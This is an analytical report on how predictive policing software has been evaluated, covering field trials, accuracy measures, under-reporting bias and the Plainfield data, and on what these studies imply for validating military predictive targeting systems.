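# What predictive policing evaluations reveal about validating predictive targeting systems

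## What crime prediction and targeting systems claim to do

Predictive policing is the use of software to forecast where crimes will occur, or who will be involved in them, so that police can act beforehand. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson dated the idea to around 2009 and described its quick spread across the United States. Researchers then tested a handful of the tools in controlled trials and published the results. Armed forces now have software to help them judge where the next attack will come and which people or vehicles in a surveillance video are hostile, but outsiders can see very little evidence of how well it works. The police trials are the closest public evidence on what it takes to validate such a system, which means gathering evidence that it is fit for one stated use under stated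 conditions.

### Predicting places

A place-based prediction forecasts that an event will occur in a given small area during a given period. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested such predictions in Los Angeles, comparing an algorithm with the police department's own crime analysts in three divisions between 2011 and 2013.

Once an hour, the police records system sent new reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles to a remote server, with the address, date, time and type of each crime. At 4 a.m. each day, the program re-estimated its model from the previous 365 days of reports and scored every 150-by-150-metre square in the division. Commanders printed a map of the 20 highest-scoring squares and handed it out at roll call. Officers were to "get in the box" whenever they had time between calls, and they chose what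 to do there. They logged their arrival and departure on the in-car terminal, so the researchers could measure how long each box was patrolled. The 20 squares covered about 1.3% of the Southwest division and 0.4% of the larger Foothill division.

Two of the paper's seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol, which sold this kind of forecast to police forces and later renamed itself Geolitica. Five of the seven held PredPol stock. HunchLab, made by the company Azavea, used more kinds of data (weather, season, socioeconomic factors, sporting events) and updated its predictions for every shift. The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, built its own model, which estimated the risk of property crime in block-sized squares one month at a time.

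### Predicting people

Person-based prediction scores or ranks individuals by their predicted involvement in violence or crime. The best-known case is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, described in a comparison of police and military algorithms, Deeks, *Predicting Enemies* (2018). The list ranked up to about 1,400 people by their chance of involvement in a shooting or homicide, using their past offences, their reported gang affiliations and the criminal records of people arrested with them. Officers then visited some of those listed at home to warn them and offer social services.

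"Involvement" covered victims as well as perpetrators. A man could rank high because he was likely to shoot someone or to be shot, and an officer at his door could not tell which from the rank alone. Ranking by association can also mislead, as Deeks illustrates with Beware, a program that gave people and addresses a red, yellow or green threat level. A pastor who befriends a group of young men with arrest records might be rated red because he spends so much time with them.

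### The military counterparts

Both types of police tool have military counterparts. Military forecasts of violent events resemble place-based prediction. According to Deeks, the US military used an algorithm in 2006 to help anticipate where insurgents in Iraq were placing roadside bombs. Other military systems use video, phone contacts or patterns of movement to flag people or objects as hostile, and these are closer to the Chicago list. This report calls both kinds of military system predictive targeting systems. Those that only advise, while military personnel formally keep the decision, are AI decision support systems. Deeks limits her argument to these systems.

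Military targeting resembles predictive policing less closely in how predictions are used. If a Los Angeles crime map marks the wrong area, a patrol loses some minutes. Deeks notes that police aim to deter crime, whereas the military aims to capture or kill enemy combatants. The category that a military system has to predict is also partly legal. Under the law of armed conflict, civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities, so the same person may be a lawful target one day and not the next. Lawyers dispute what counts as direct participation.

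The two fields also share some mathematics. Seismologists have long known that an earthquake raises the chance of further earthquakes nearby, and Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), applied the seismologists' models of aftershocks to burglary. The version in the Los Angeles trial gives each square a crime rate at time t of

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

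where the sum runs over past crimes in that square, at times tᵢ. The background rate μ is high where crime is chronic. Each crime then adds a temporary increase: θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and 1/ω is the average delay before they come. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a square has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and the average delay is ten days. A burglary adds 0.02 at once, which triples the rate. Ten days later the addition has shrunk to about 0.007.

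Mohler, Brantingham and the mathematician Andrea Bertozzi, who reported the Los Angeles trial, had also worked with Erik Lewis on *Self-Exciting Point Process Models of Civilian Deaths in Iraq* (2012). They fitted the aftershock model to records of violent civilian deaths in Najaf, Mosul, Fallujah and the Karkh district of Baghdad from March 2003 to the end of 2007. Burglary studies had assumed a constant background rate, but in Iraq the rate changed with troop levels and politics, so the model had to be adjusted before it fitted well. In Karkh, the version with a constant background attributed 94% of the events to earlier events. When the researchers let the background vary over time, that share fell to 36% on the same records. The difference would matter to a commander, because violence that spreads from one attack to the next calls for a quick local response and a rising background does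 not.

Lewis and colleagues judged their models by how closely they fitted past events, with a penalty for extra parameters. Their paper is good evidence that violence in Iraq clustered in time, but they did not test any forecasts, so it does not show how often a prediction from such a model would have come true.

The two projects also shared funding. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge grants from the research offices of the US Air Force, Navy and Army, as well as civilian science funding, and one of the Navy grants also paid for the Iraq work. None of this shows that an army adopted a police product. Deeks wrote in 2018 that she had found no evidence of the US military studying police algorithms, though she said it might already have comparable ones.

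### Four claims that need different evidence

People who say that one of these systems "works" may be making any of four claims.

1. The predictions are accurate. To test this, someone has to record predictions in advance and compare them with what happened.
2. The predictions beat existing practice. This takes a rival, such as a crime analyst or an intelligence officer, who forecasts the same events for the same period.
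3. Acting on the predictions improves outcomes. Here the comparison is between places or days on which people acted on the predictions and similar ones on which they did not.
4. The errors and side effects are acceptable. Evaluators can count the errors and find out who bears them, but somebody still has to judge whether the benefit is worth it.

A system can meet one of these claims and fail another. A map that marks the same four bars every Saturday night will be accurate but give the desk sergeant no new information. Even if a map predicts crime better than the sergeant does, it won't reduce crime if officers are too busy to follow it or if their presence doesn't deter the crime in question. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist who helped to run a trial in Philadelphia, told the National Academies workshop that predictive policing needs both an accurate prediction and a well-run response.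 He also argued that the fair comparison is with what police do now, since a sergeant who sends extra cars to a "bad" neighbourhood is also making a prediction, with his own biases and no record of his reasons.

That argument about the choice of baseline is sound, but it is weaker for the fourth claim, because a tool may predict better than the sergeant and still lead police to stop too many people who have done nothing.

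### The basic measures

Measuring a system's accuracy requires more than one number. In a hypothetical example, a city is divided into 10,000 squares, crime occurs in 100 of them during a shift, and the system flags 200.

| | Crime occurred | No crime occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,720 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, here 20 of 200, or 10%. The capture rate, which other fields call recall or sensitivity, is the share of actual events that the system predicted, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the event that the system flags, here 180 of 9,900, or 1.8%. Lift is how many times better the system does than a stated baseline. Random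 flags would be correct 1% of the time, so the lift over chance is ten.

The same system therefore has a false positive rate below 2%, yet nine out of ten of its flags are wrong. Both figures are correct, but a salesman will cite the first and a critic the second. The share of all squares classified correctly is a worse guide than either. The system scores 97.4% on that measure, while a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

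Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If c is the capture rate, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, then

precision = cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

If crime becomes ten times rarer, so that b is 0.1%, while c and f stay as they are in the table, precision drops from 10% to about 1.1%, even though the software has not changed. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to move a system from a common event to a rare one, or from a violent district to a quiet one. It is worse for person-based tools, because the 180 wrong flags are then people.

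### What Deeks and Suchman concluded about war

Deeks expected militaries to adopt tools like those the police use, and wanted them to learn from the problems police and courts had already had. Her main technical worry was data. Researchers who built an algorithm for bail decisions in New York had the records of more than 500,000 defendants, knew which of them police had arrested again, and could test the algorithm on another 200,000. An army in a foreign country will have no comparable data. She also recounts how a US missile-defence programme shot down two friendly aircraft. It was written for the upper atmosphere, where it was reasonable to assume that every target was hostile, but the military used it lower down, where some targets were not.

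Deeks concluded that careful use of algorithms might improve decisions about detention and targeting if the military tests them, retests them periodically, and treats a prediction as one piece of evidence among others. She also wanted the armed forces to be open about how, why and on what legal basis they use such tools. Otherwise, she argued, they would create a "double black box," in which an algorithm that is hard to explain is used inside an operation that is hard to oversee.

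Lucy Suchman, a scholar of science and technology, is much less hopeful. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), she argues that talk of "accuracy" confuses whether a weapon hits its chosen target with whether that target was legitimate, which no improvement in the weapon can settle. In one of her examples, a 2010 strike in the Uruzgan district of Afghanistan, US weapons worked as their operators intended and killed 23 unarmed people whom a network of drone crews and ground troops had wrongly identified as a threat. Suchman concludes that more automated data analysis can only make this kind of targeting worse.

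The distinction holds even if one rejects the conclusion, and it is more useful than the conclusion for validation. A burglary report is an imperfect record, but most people would agree on what it records. There is no equivalent report for "hostile", so a high score against "hostile" labels may show only that the software's output matches the judgment of whoever wrote the labels.

Suchman's later essay *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the comparison with policing directly. She writes that neither the US Department of Defense nor its allies publish the details outsiders would need to assess whether threat prediction is valid, whereas in predictive policing the news organisation The Markup found that fewer than 1% of the predictions it examined matched reported crimes. That percentage is a precision, and on its own it does not show that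 the tool was useless. The rare-crime version of the invented city has a precision of 1.1% and still beats chance about elevenfold. Such a tip may be worth having for patrol officers with an hour to spare, but it would be indefensible as grounds for treating a particular person as dangerous, which is the kind of decision that military systems that flag people are used for.

### Predictive policing in 2026

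Chicago retired its list in 2019, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. Ferguson told the National Academies workshop that many early programmes had ended or changed their design, but that predictive analytics had become a common part of everyday police systems, where it attracts less notice than a named product.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned person-based AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess someone's risk of committing a crime. The ban still allows software that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. It does not cover ordinary place-based forecasts, and the Act exempts all systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

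Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, reported for the Associated Press that the US Border Patrol scans number plates across the country and uses an algorithm to flag vehicles by their origin, destination and route. Agents alert local police to flagged vehicles, and the police use a traffic offence as the stated reason for a stop. The Border Patrol's parent agency says a strict policy framework and constitutional protections govern its use of plate readers.

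Nobody has published how often these flags are right. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official, from a different sector, knew of no successful interdiction based on plate patterns alone. A Texas deputy who had searched a flagged driver's car and found nothing said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens." If read as estimates of precision, the agent's figure is 85% and the deputy's is about 10%.

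The programme also draws on financial records. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) identified Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in Washington State and Texas. One of them had reviewed the financial activity of a man driving across Montana in May 2026. A highway patrolman stopped him, citing an obstructed number plate, and charged him with driving under the influence. He then faced a drug charge over marijuana in the car. According to *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, by the privacy group EPIC, the agency has refused to explain how it obtained the financial data.

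No one can say whether that stop counts as a correct prediction. Cox reports that the units select people they do not suspect of any specific crime. Without a predicted offence, almost anything an officer finds in the car can be counted as a success.

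## Choosing an outcome to test against when records are incomplete

A burglary forecast specifies an offence, a place and a period, so an evaluator can compare it with a record of what happened, which researchers call the ground truth. For crime, that record is nearly always the police database, which includes only crimes that someone reported or an officer discovered. Forecasting models learn from the same database, so a model can match police records well and still predict crime poorly.

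Suppose two areas, North and South, each have 100 burglaries a year. Victims report 60% of them in North and 30% in South, so the police have 60 reports from North and 30 from South. A model trained on those reports predicts the same numbers for the following year. If nothing changes, the new reports match the predictions and the model gets a perfect score. A force that assigns patrols in proportion to the predictions will send twice as many to North as to South, although both areas have the same number of burglaries. Testing on later data, the usual safeguard against a model that has only memorised its training data, doesn't reveal this error because the later reports have the same gaps. Even if South had 190 burglaries to North's 100, it would look slightly safer, with 57 reports against 60.

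Under-reporting distorts an evaluation less when the reporting rate is the same everywhere. In the invented city of the previous section, crime occurred in 20 of the 200 flagged squares and in 80 of the others. If victims everywhere report 40% of these crimes, the records contain 8 hits and 32 misses. Measured precision drops from 10% to 4%, because 12 correct flags now look like false alarms, but the capture rate is still 20% and the lift over chance is still ten. If the model learned where to flag from past reports, however, we would expect reporting rates to be higher in the flagged squares. If victims report 60% of crimes there and 30% elsewhere, the records contain 12 hits and 24 misses. The measured capture rate rises to 33% and the lift to almost 17, even though the system is no better than before.

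### From a burglary to a data point

*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) separates reporting, when somebody tells the police about a crime, from recording, when the police accept the complaint as a crime. A crime can drop out of the data at either step. It cites research from Kensington in which middle-class victims tended to report crimes and have them recorded, police often rejected reports from white working-class residents, and racially mixed communities were less willing to report at all. The paper merges the two steps into a single reporting rate, the number of crimes in the police database divided by the number that occurred, because police forces almost never release the information needed to separate them.

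The time of a crime may also be uncertain. If the family left on Friday morning, the burglary could have happened at any hour of almost three days. The Markup compared forecasts with crime reports in Plainfield, New Jersey, where each forecast covered a shift of just under 12 hours. If an officer writes down the hour of discovery, a correct forecast may be counted as a miss, or a miss as correct. Assault victims usually know when the crime happened, but some report it much later. Klemmer, Neill and Jarvis (2018), in *Modeling Rape Reporting Delays Using Spatial, Temporal and Social Features*, modelled how the delay between a rape and its report varies across New York and Los Angeles. Long delays are a problem for any model that relies on recent events. In the earlier aftershock example, a burglary reported ten days late would reach the model after most of the temporary rise in risk had passed.

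The way police classify an incident can also hide the crime that was forecast. Plainfield's police follow an FBI rule that counts only the most serious offence in an incident. If a burglar kills the occupant, the incident is recorded as a murder, and a correct burglary forecast is scored as a miss. One of the department's most common categories, "offenses not covered by other classes", included both public drinking and kidnapping. Police also have reasons to choose one category over another, since crime counts also measure their performance. In *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) quotes a 1941 warning that departments tend to "report those facts which show a good administrative record".

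Finally, software has to turn each address into a point on a map. Some Plainfield reports gave only a street corner. Others gave a round-numbered address that did not exist, which The Markup's reporters took to mean the whole block. Google's address service often placed addresses in plainly wrong locations, or hundreds or thousands of feet from where other services placed them. The forecast boxes were about 500 feet wide, so one such error can place a burglary outside its box. The reporters checked or placed hundreds of addresses by hand and widened the boxes to 600 feet, which favored the software because crimes outside the original boxes could count as hits.

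### How often victims report

The US National Crime Victimization Survey asks a sample of households what crimes they have suffered and whether the police found out. The percentages below, from *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), are the shares of crimes reported to police.

| Type of crime | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72.4% | 75.0% |
| Robbery | 42.4% | 73.4% |
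| Aggravated assault | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Burglary | 42.2% | 40.7% |
| Simple assault | 40.9% | 40.4% |
| Other theft | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46.0% | 23.6% |
| All violent crime surveyed | 44.7% | 47.9% |
| All property crime surveyed | 29.9% | 30.5% |

Police hear of about three in four car thefts but only two in five burglaries, so their records are a much firmer basis for testing forecasts of car theft than of burglary. Victims may not report a crime because they fear reprisals, doubt that the police can help, or think the matter is private or trivial.

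The robbery and rape figures should be treated with caution. Both changes are statistically significant, but robbery victims seem unlikely to have become so much more willing to call the police within a year. The margins of error are also wider than usual, because the survey gave half its 2024 sample a new questionnaire and the table uses only the half that answered the old one.

The new questionnaire also casts some doubt on the old one. Its estimate for 2024 was 138.0 property crimes per 1,000 households, compared with 97.6 from the old version (Truman and Tapp, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, 2026). The crime analyst Jeff Asher points out in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (2026) that the gap is generally larger for types of crime that are reported less often. If most of the extra crimes were not reported to the police, the true reporting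 rates are lower than those in the table. Truman and Tapp's preliminary results for 2025 include no reporting rates, and their final report is due in 2027.

National rates also can't show whether North and South differ. Who lives in each area isn't a safe guide to the direction of any difference, because American evidence conflicts on which groups report less. Isaac cites a study of the survey's data from 1973 to 2005 in which non-white victims were less likely to report. The Markup cites a 2019 federal report in which white victims were less likely to report than Black or Hispanic victims.

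### Who controls each outcome

An evaluator can choose among at least four outcomes, which this table lists from most to least influenced by the police.

| Outcome | What it measures | Who controls it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | Police decisions to detain someone | Officers | Crimes without an arrest; wrongful arrests count |
| Incidents found by officers | Offences visible to police on duty | Commanders, who choose where to patrol, and officers | Offences indoors or where nobody patrols |
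| Victim reports | Crimes that victims or witnesses disclose and police accept | Victims and witnesses, then the recording officer | Victims who stay silent; complaints police reject |
| Victim surveys | Crimes that people describe to an interviewer | A statistical agency and its respondents | Murder; people who refuse; small areas |

Arrests are the weakest outcome to test against. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles says that tools meant to predict who will commit a crime often predict something nobody can validate, because the only outcome data are arrests. The problem resembles Suchman's objection to "hostile" labels in war, because in both cases the institution being evaluated also produces the data used to evaluate it.

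The number of incidents officers find can change greatly even when the public's behaviour does not. Isaac reports that after New York police adopted a strategy of pursuing minor offences, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, and those made by the department's housing unit rose from none to 3,769. A model trained on those records would have shown a surge in drug crime in public housing.

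Victim reports depend less on patrols, but police can still affect them. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. The criminologist Charlotte Gill warned the workshop that a programme which improves trust may look worse in police figures because more victims come forward. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which models crime policy in Bolivia, keeps simulated crimes and simulated reports as separate outputs for that reason.

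Victim reports are still the best of the four for scoring a daily burglary forecast. They give a date and an address for a large share of burglaries without requiring an officer to have been nearby. A survey of a few thousand households can't provide that coverage, but it can show how far to trust the reports.

### Drug records in Oakland

In the best-known attempt to measure the gap between police records and crime, *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug crime in Oakland, California, without using police data. They built an artificial population with the same demographic make-up as the city's and combined it with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid.

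Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in two areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, and their residents were largely non-white and low-income.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in the records. Black residents would have faced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group. These forecasts would probably have scored well against later Oakland drug arrests, as long as officers kept making arrests in the same neighbourhoods.

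The estimate has weaknesses. It applies a national survey to one city, counts users rather than offences, and assumes that users commit all their drug crimes at home. Lum answers the last objection in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where she worked. She writes that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession. The other third involved dealing, which the estimate may well misplace. A few busy street markets could explain part of the 200-fold gap, though hardly all of it.

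PredPol instead replied that it did not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests in its forecasts at all. Azavea likewise said that HunchLab modelled property and violent crime from victims' reports. The Markup's findings in Plainfield fit PredPol's account, since the forecasts there covered vehicle theft, burglary, robbery, aggravated assault and gun crime, but no drug offences. The Markup (2021) also noted that Lum and Isaac had not examined any predictions the company actually made. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* recounts that the Oakland police considered PredPol and turned it down, so there were no predictions to examine there.

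Lum answers that she and Isaac chose drug crime because an outside estimate existed for it, and that the problem is not limited to drug crime. Police attention skews some records, people's willingness to call the police skews others, and a model will learn either pattern. She adds that the Oakland data included incidents that did not lead to an arrest, although the article referred to arrests.

PredPol's reply is a good defence of its own product. The Oakland study can't show that the company's burglary forecasts were biased, and drug offences are close to the worst case for police records because they rarely have a victim who will call the police. The reply doesn't refute Lum's general argument, but the Oakland study provides no evidence of how unevenly victims report crime, or of whether the unevenness is large enough to matter.

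### Victim reports in Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, addressed that question with a simulation modelled on Bogotá, Colombia. The local chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 people across Bogotá's 19 urban districts, and the results are much more detailed locally than those published from the American survey. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents were victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of those victims told the police.

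The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes with an aftershock model, and matched each district's total to its population and the share of victims found there by a survey. They then randomly marked some of those crimes as "reported", at each district's reporting rate. They trained one forecasting model on all the crimes and another on the reported ones, each over 1,500 days. For each of the next 189 days, they selected the 50 one-kilometre squares where each model predicted the most crime, about 5.7% of the city. They repeated all of this 50 times. The simulation contained no arrests or patrols, so any consistent difference between the two models had to come from reporting.

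Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate of any district, 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, 13%. The model trained on reports gave it, on average, only 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126.1% of its true number, or about three squares too many each day. A square in the Rafael Uribe Uribe district, where 15% of victims reported, needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A much simpler model that only averaged past counts in each square produced similar distortions, so the aftershock mathematics was not the cause.

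These figures come from simulated crimes, and their size depends on how widely reporting rates vary across Bogotá. The distortion would be smaller in a city where rates run from 40% to 50%. The survey also combined all types of crime. Since Americans report car theft about three times as often as other theft, some of the difference between Bogotá's districts may reflect which crimes happen there rather than how willing people are to call the police. If so, a forecast for a single offence might be less distorted. However, the simulation made forecasting easier than it would be in practice, because Akpinar and colleagues used the same type of model to generate the crimes and to forecast them.

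One remedy for underreporting is to divide each prediction by the local reporting rate. When Akpinar and colleagues tried this, most districts got about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. The correction raises every prediction in a district by the same factor, so it can't show which squares had the unreported crimes. They write that fixing this would require separate surveys in hundreds of very small areas. The remedy might work somewhat better at full scale, because they used only a fortieth of the city's population to save computing time, which made the counts in each square noisier. But they also gave every square in a district the same reporting rate. Rates in a real district will differ from street to street, which would make the remedy work worse.

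### Checks an evaluator can run

**An evaluator can check the records against a second, independent source.** A source is independent if its gaps have different causes. In Medellín, Colombia, health institutions and municipal family offices notify a public-health system of violence in the home and violence against women. *Changing contribution of a shared neighbourhood pattern* (2026) mapped these notifications by neighbourhood. They do not depend on a call to the police, but they have their own gaps. The family offices supplied between 60% and 71% of notifications of non-sexual violence each year, but almost none of those of sexual violence. If health and police records rank neighbourhoods differently, the evaluator knows where to look more closely. If they agree, the evaluator should be more confident in them but not certain, since some people avoid every public office.

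Police records and the victim survey both show that crime fell nationally, but neither can show whether the records rank two neighbourhoods correctly. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts the fall in police-recorded property crime from 2024 to 2025 at 12.4%, and the victim survey found a fall of 19%.

A random audit needs two samples, because wrong records and missing records are separate problems. To check for wrong records, the evaluator draws, say, 300 crime reports at random and has someone who has not seen the forecasts re-code the offence, time and location from the original paperwork. If 15 reports are in the wrong square, the error rate is 5%, give or take about 2.5 points. To check for missing records, interviewers visit randomly chosen squares, both flagged and unflagged, and ask residents what has happened there. The unflagged squares are essential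 because a model trained on reports is most likely to have missed crime there.

**Evaluators can recompute the results under several plausible reporting rates.** North had 60 recorded burglaries and South had 30. Dividing each count by an assumed reporting rate estimates how many burglaries actually occurred.

| Assumed rate, North | Assumed rate, South | Implied burglaries, North | Implied burglaries, South |
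|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 133 | 67 |
| 50% | 35% | 120 | 86 |
| 60% | 30% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 25% | 100 | 120 |

The reporting rates have to vary between areas. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulated patrols in Baltimore, applied one average rate to every neighbourhood and lists that as a limitation. A single rate changes every area's total but not the ranking of areas, so it can't reveal errors in the ranking, which matter most here. To rescore individual forecasts, the evaluator can add the missing crimes back at random, many times over, and measure how much precision and the capture rate change. Placing the added crimes where reported crimes already cluster assumes that the model is right, so some runs should spread them more widely.

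If North stays ahead under every pair of rates consistent with the local evidence, the forecast's ranking is probably sound. If the order changes, as it does in the last row, evaluators cannot tell from police records alone which area needs the patrols, even if the model scores well against them.

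## Measuring accuracy before anyone acts on the predictions

Suppose a forecast marks a street for burglary tonight, a patrol car spends the evening there, and nobody breaks in. Either the forecast was wrong or the patrol deterred the burglar, and the police records look the same in both cases. Patrols can also raise the crime count because officers find extra incidents. A silent test avoids both problems because evaluators record the predictions and score them later, without anyone acting on them.

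### The silent tests in Kent and Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues ran silent tests of their aftershock algorithm in England and California. In Kent, from January to April 2013, the algorithm and a police crime analyst each chose twenty 150-metre boxes for every 12-hour shift in two divisions, Maidstone and Sevenoaks. No officer received either set of boxes. The analyst's task was to capture as many crimes as possible over the next 24 hours, and a crime counted only if it happened strictly inside a box during the shift. The researchers dropped the days when the analyst was away, which left 58 days.

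Each day in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, a random draw decided whether officers got the algorithm's map or the analyst's, and the researchers scored the map that officers did not get. The test covered 117 days for each map. It was not completely silent, because officers were still patrolling the other map's boxes, about 9% of which were on both maps. The researchers also scored the two methods on different days, and therefore against different crimes.

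For comparison, the table also includes a simple map of the squares with the most crime in the previous seven days, which the researchers scored afterwards.

| Division | Captured by algorithm | Captured by analyst | Captured by 7-day map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 38 of 615 (6.2%) |
| Sevenoaks | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 20 of 576 (3.5%) |
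| Southwest | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 27 of 933 (2.9%) |

The algorithm captured between 1.4 and 2.2 times as large a share of crime as the analysts did. The Maidstone result is the least certain of the three. If the two methods were equally good, the algorithm would lead by at least that much about three times in 100, and a gap that large in either direction would occur about six times in 100. In Southwest, the corresponding odds are closer to one in 1,000. All three results favor the algorithm, which makes luck a poor explanation overall. But each division had only one analyst, so the comparison with "existing practice" rests on two people.

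The Southwest results also suggest how a score can change once police act on the predictions. The algorithm's capture rate fell from 4.7% to 3.9% on days when officers had its map, and Mohler and colleagues took the drop as a sign that patrols had prevented crimes in the boxes. A silent test is meant to avoid this distortion of the score. But the difference comes to eight crimes, and chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in five.

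### An index that adjusts for area

Anyone can raise a capture rate by flagging more land, and a map that flags the whole city captures everything. Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, therefore introduced the predictive accuracy index, which divides the share of crime captured by the share of area covered:

index = (n / N) ÷ (a / A)

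Here n is the number of crimes in the flagged area, N is the number in the whole study area, and a and A are the sizes of those two areas. A forecast scores 2 if 80% of crimes occur in the 40% of the area it flags. If it flags half the area and 25% of crimes occur there, it scores 0.5, which is worse than flagging at random.

Twenty boxes of 150 by 150 metres cover 0.45 square kilometres. That is 0.11% of Maidstone's 393 square kilometres, so the index there is about 85 (9.8% divided by 0.11%). Southwest covers only 34 square kilometres, so twenty boxes take up 1.3% of it and the index is 3.5.

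Most of the 24-fold gap in the index between Kent and Southwest comes from the difference in land area. Maidstone is nearly 12 times the size of Southwest, while the algorithm's capture rate there was only about twice as high. Much of Maidstone is also countryside. If 300 square kilometres of it were fields with no recorded crime, and the researchers had left them out of the study area, the index would have dropped from 85 to 20 with the same boxes and the same burglaries.

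Chainey and colleagues thought their index would suit any study area. They devised it partly because an older measure, crimes per square kilometre of flagged land, did not reflect how far a forecast narrowed down a large territory. That reason is fair when the police don't know which parts of the territory matter, but weak for farmland, where they already know that few cars are stolen. Mohler and colleagues warn against comparing their index values between regions, since the values also depend on the mix of crimes and the length of the forecast. Comparisons within one division are safe. In Maidstone, the algorithm's 85.2 and the analyst's 59.6 are based on the same land area, and their ratio is 1.4, the same as the ratio of the capture rates.

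The formula can also be rearranged as (n / a) ÷ (N / A), the density of crime inside the boxes divided by the density across the whole area. The index therefore measures lift over boxes placed at random, not how often a flagged box contains a crime. In Southwest, the algorithm flagged 20 boxes in each of two shifts on 117 days, or about 4,700 box-shifts, and captured 46 crimes, a precision of about 1%. An officer who stayed in a flagged box for the full 12 hours would have been there for one of the target crimes about once in 100 shifts, compared with about once in 230 for the analyst's boxes.

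### An accidental silent test in Plainfield

The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, paid PredPol $20,500 for a first year of forecasts but, by their own account, hardly looked at them. This gave reporters an unplanned silent test, in which they could check predictions that police had mostly not acted on. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* covers 23,760 predictions from 25 February to 18 December 2018. According to police records, an officer was inside the predicted area during the predicted shift for only 129 of them, and the reporters removed those before scoring the rest.

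There is some evidence that officers did patrol the boxes. PredPol's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant, since retired, who said he trained more than 100 officers to do it. If they went without logging their visits, patrols may have prevented some of the predicted crimes. But a captain in the department told The Markup that he did not know how the sergeant had reached that conclusion, and the visit records fit the captain's account much better.

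Of the 5,722 unpatrolled predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6%) matched a reported crime. Of the software's 10,141 burglary predictions, eight (0.1%) matched one of the 116 reported burglaries. The Markup concluded that the software had done slightly better than choosing locations at random.

The Markup did not calculate how often random predictions would succeed, so this report estimates it. Plainfield covers about 6 square miles, so each 600-foot box used for scoring takes up about 0.22% of the city. The period lasted 297 days, or 594 half-days, and each prediction covered roughly one half-day. A crime at a random place and time therefore had a chance of about 0.0022 ÷ 594, or 3.6 in a million, of falling inside any one prediction. A random prediction would succeed about 0.05% of the time for the 139 robberies and assaults, and about 0.04% of the time for the 116 burglaries.

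The software's lift over chance was thus about eleven for robbery and assault and about two for burglary. Random boxes would have produced about three robbery and assault matches, compared with the software's 32, and about four burglary matches, compared with its eight. Random boxes would produce eight or more burglary matches about 7% of the time, so the burglary result may be luck. The Markup's comparison to a dartboard is fair for the burglary forecasts but understates the accuracy of the robbery and assault forecasts.

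The lift of eleven is a little high, however, because some predictions overlapped and the 32 matches involved only 20 separate crimes. If each crime is counted once, the lift falls to about seven.

The low precision came largely from the number of predictions. PredPol issued 80 a day for a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes of any kind in one day. Even if all 139 robberies and assaults had each matched exactly one prediction, precision would have been only 2.4%. The equivalent maximum for burglary was 1.1%. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that when her department complained about the software, the company warned that it might not work well in places with little crime.

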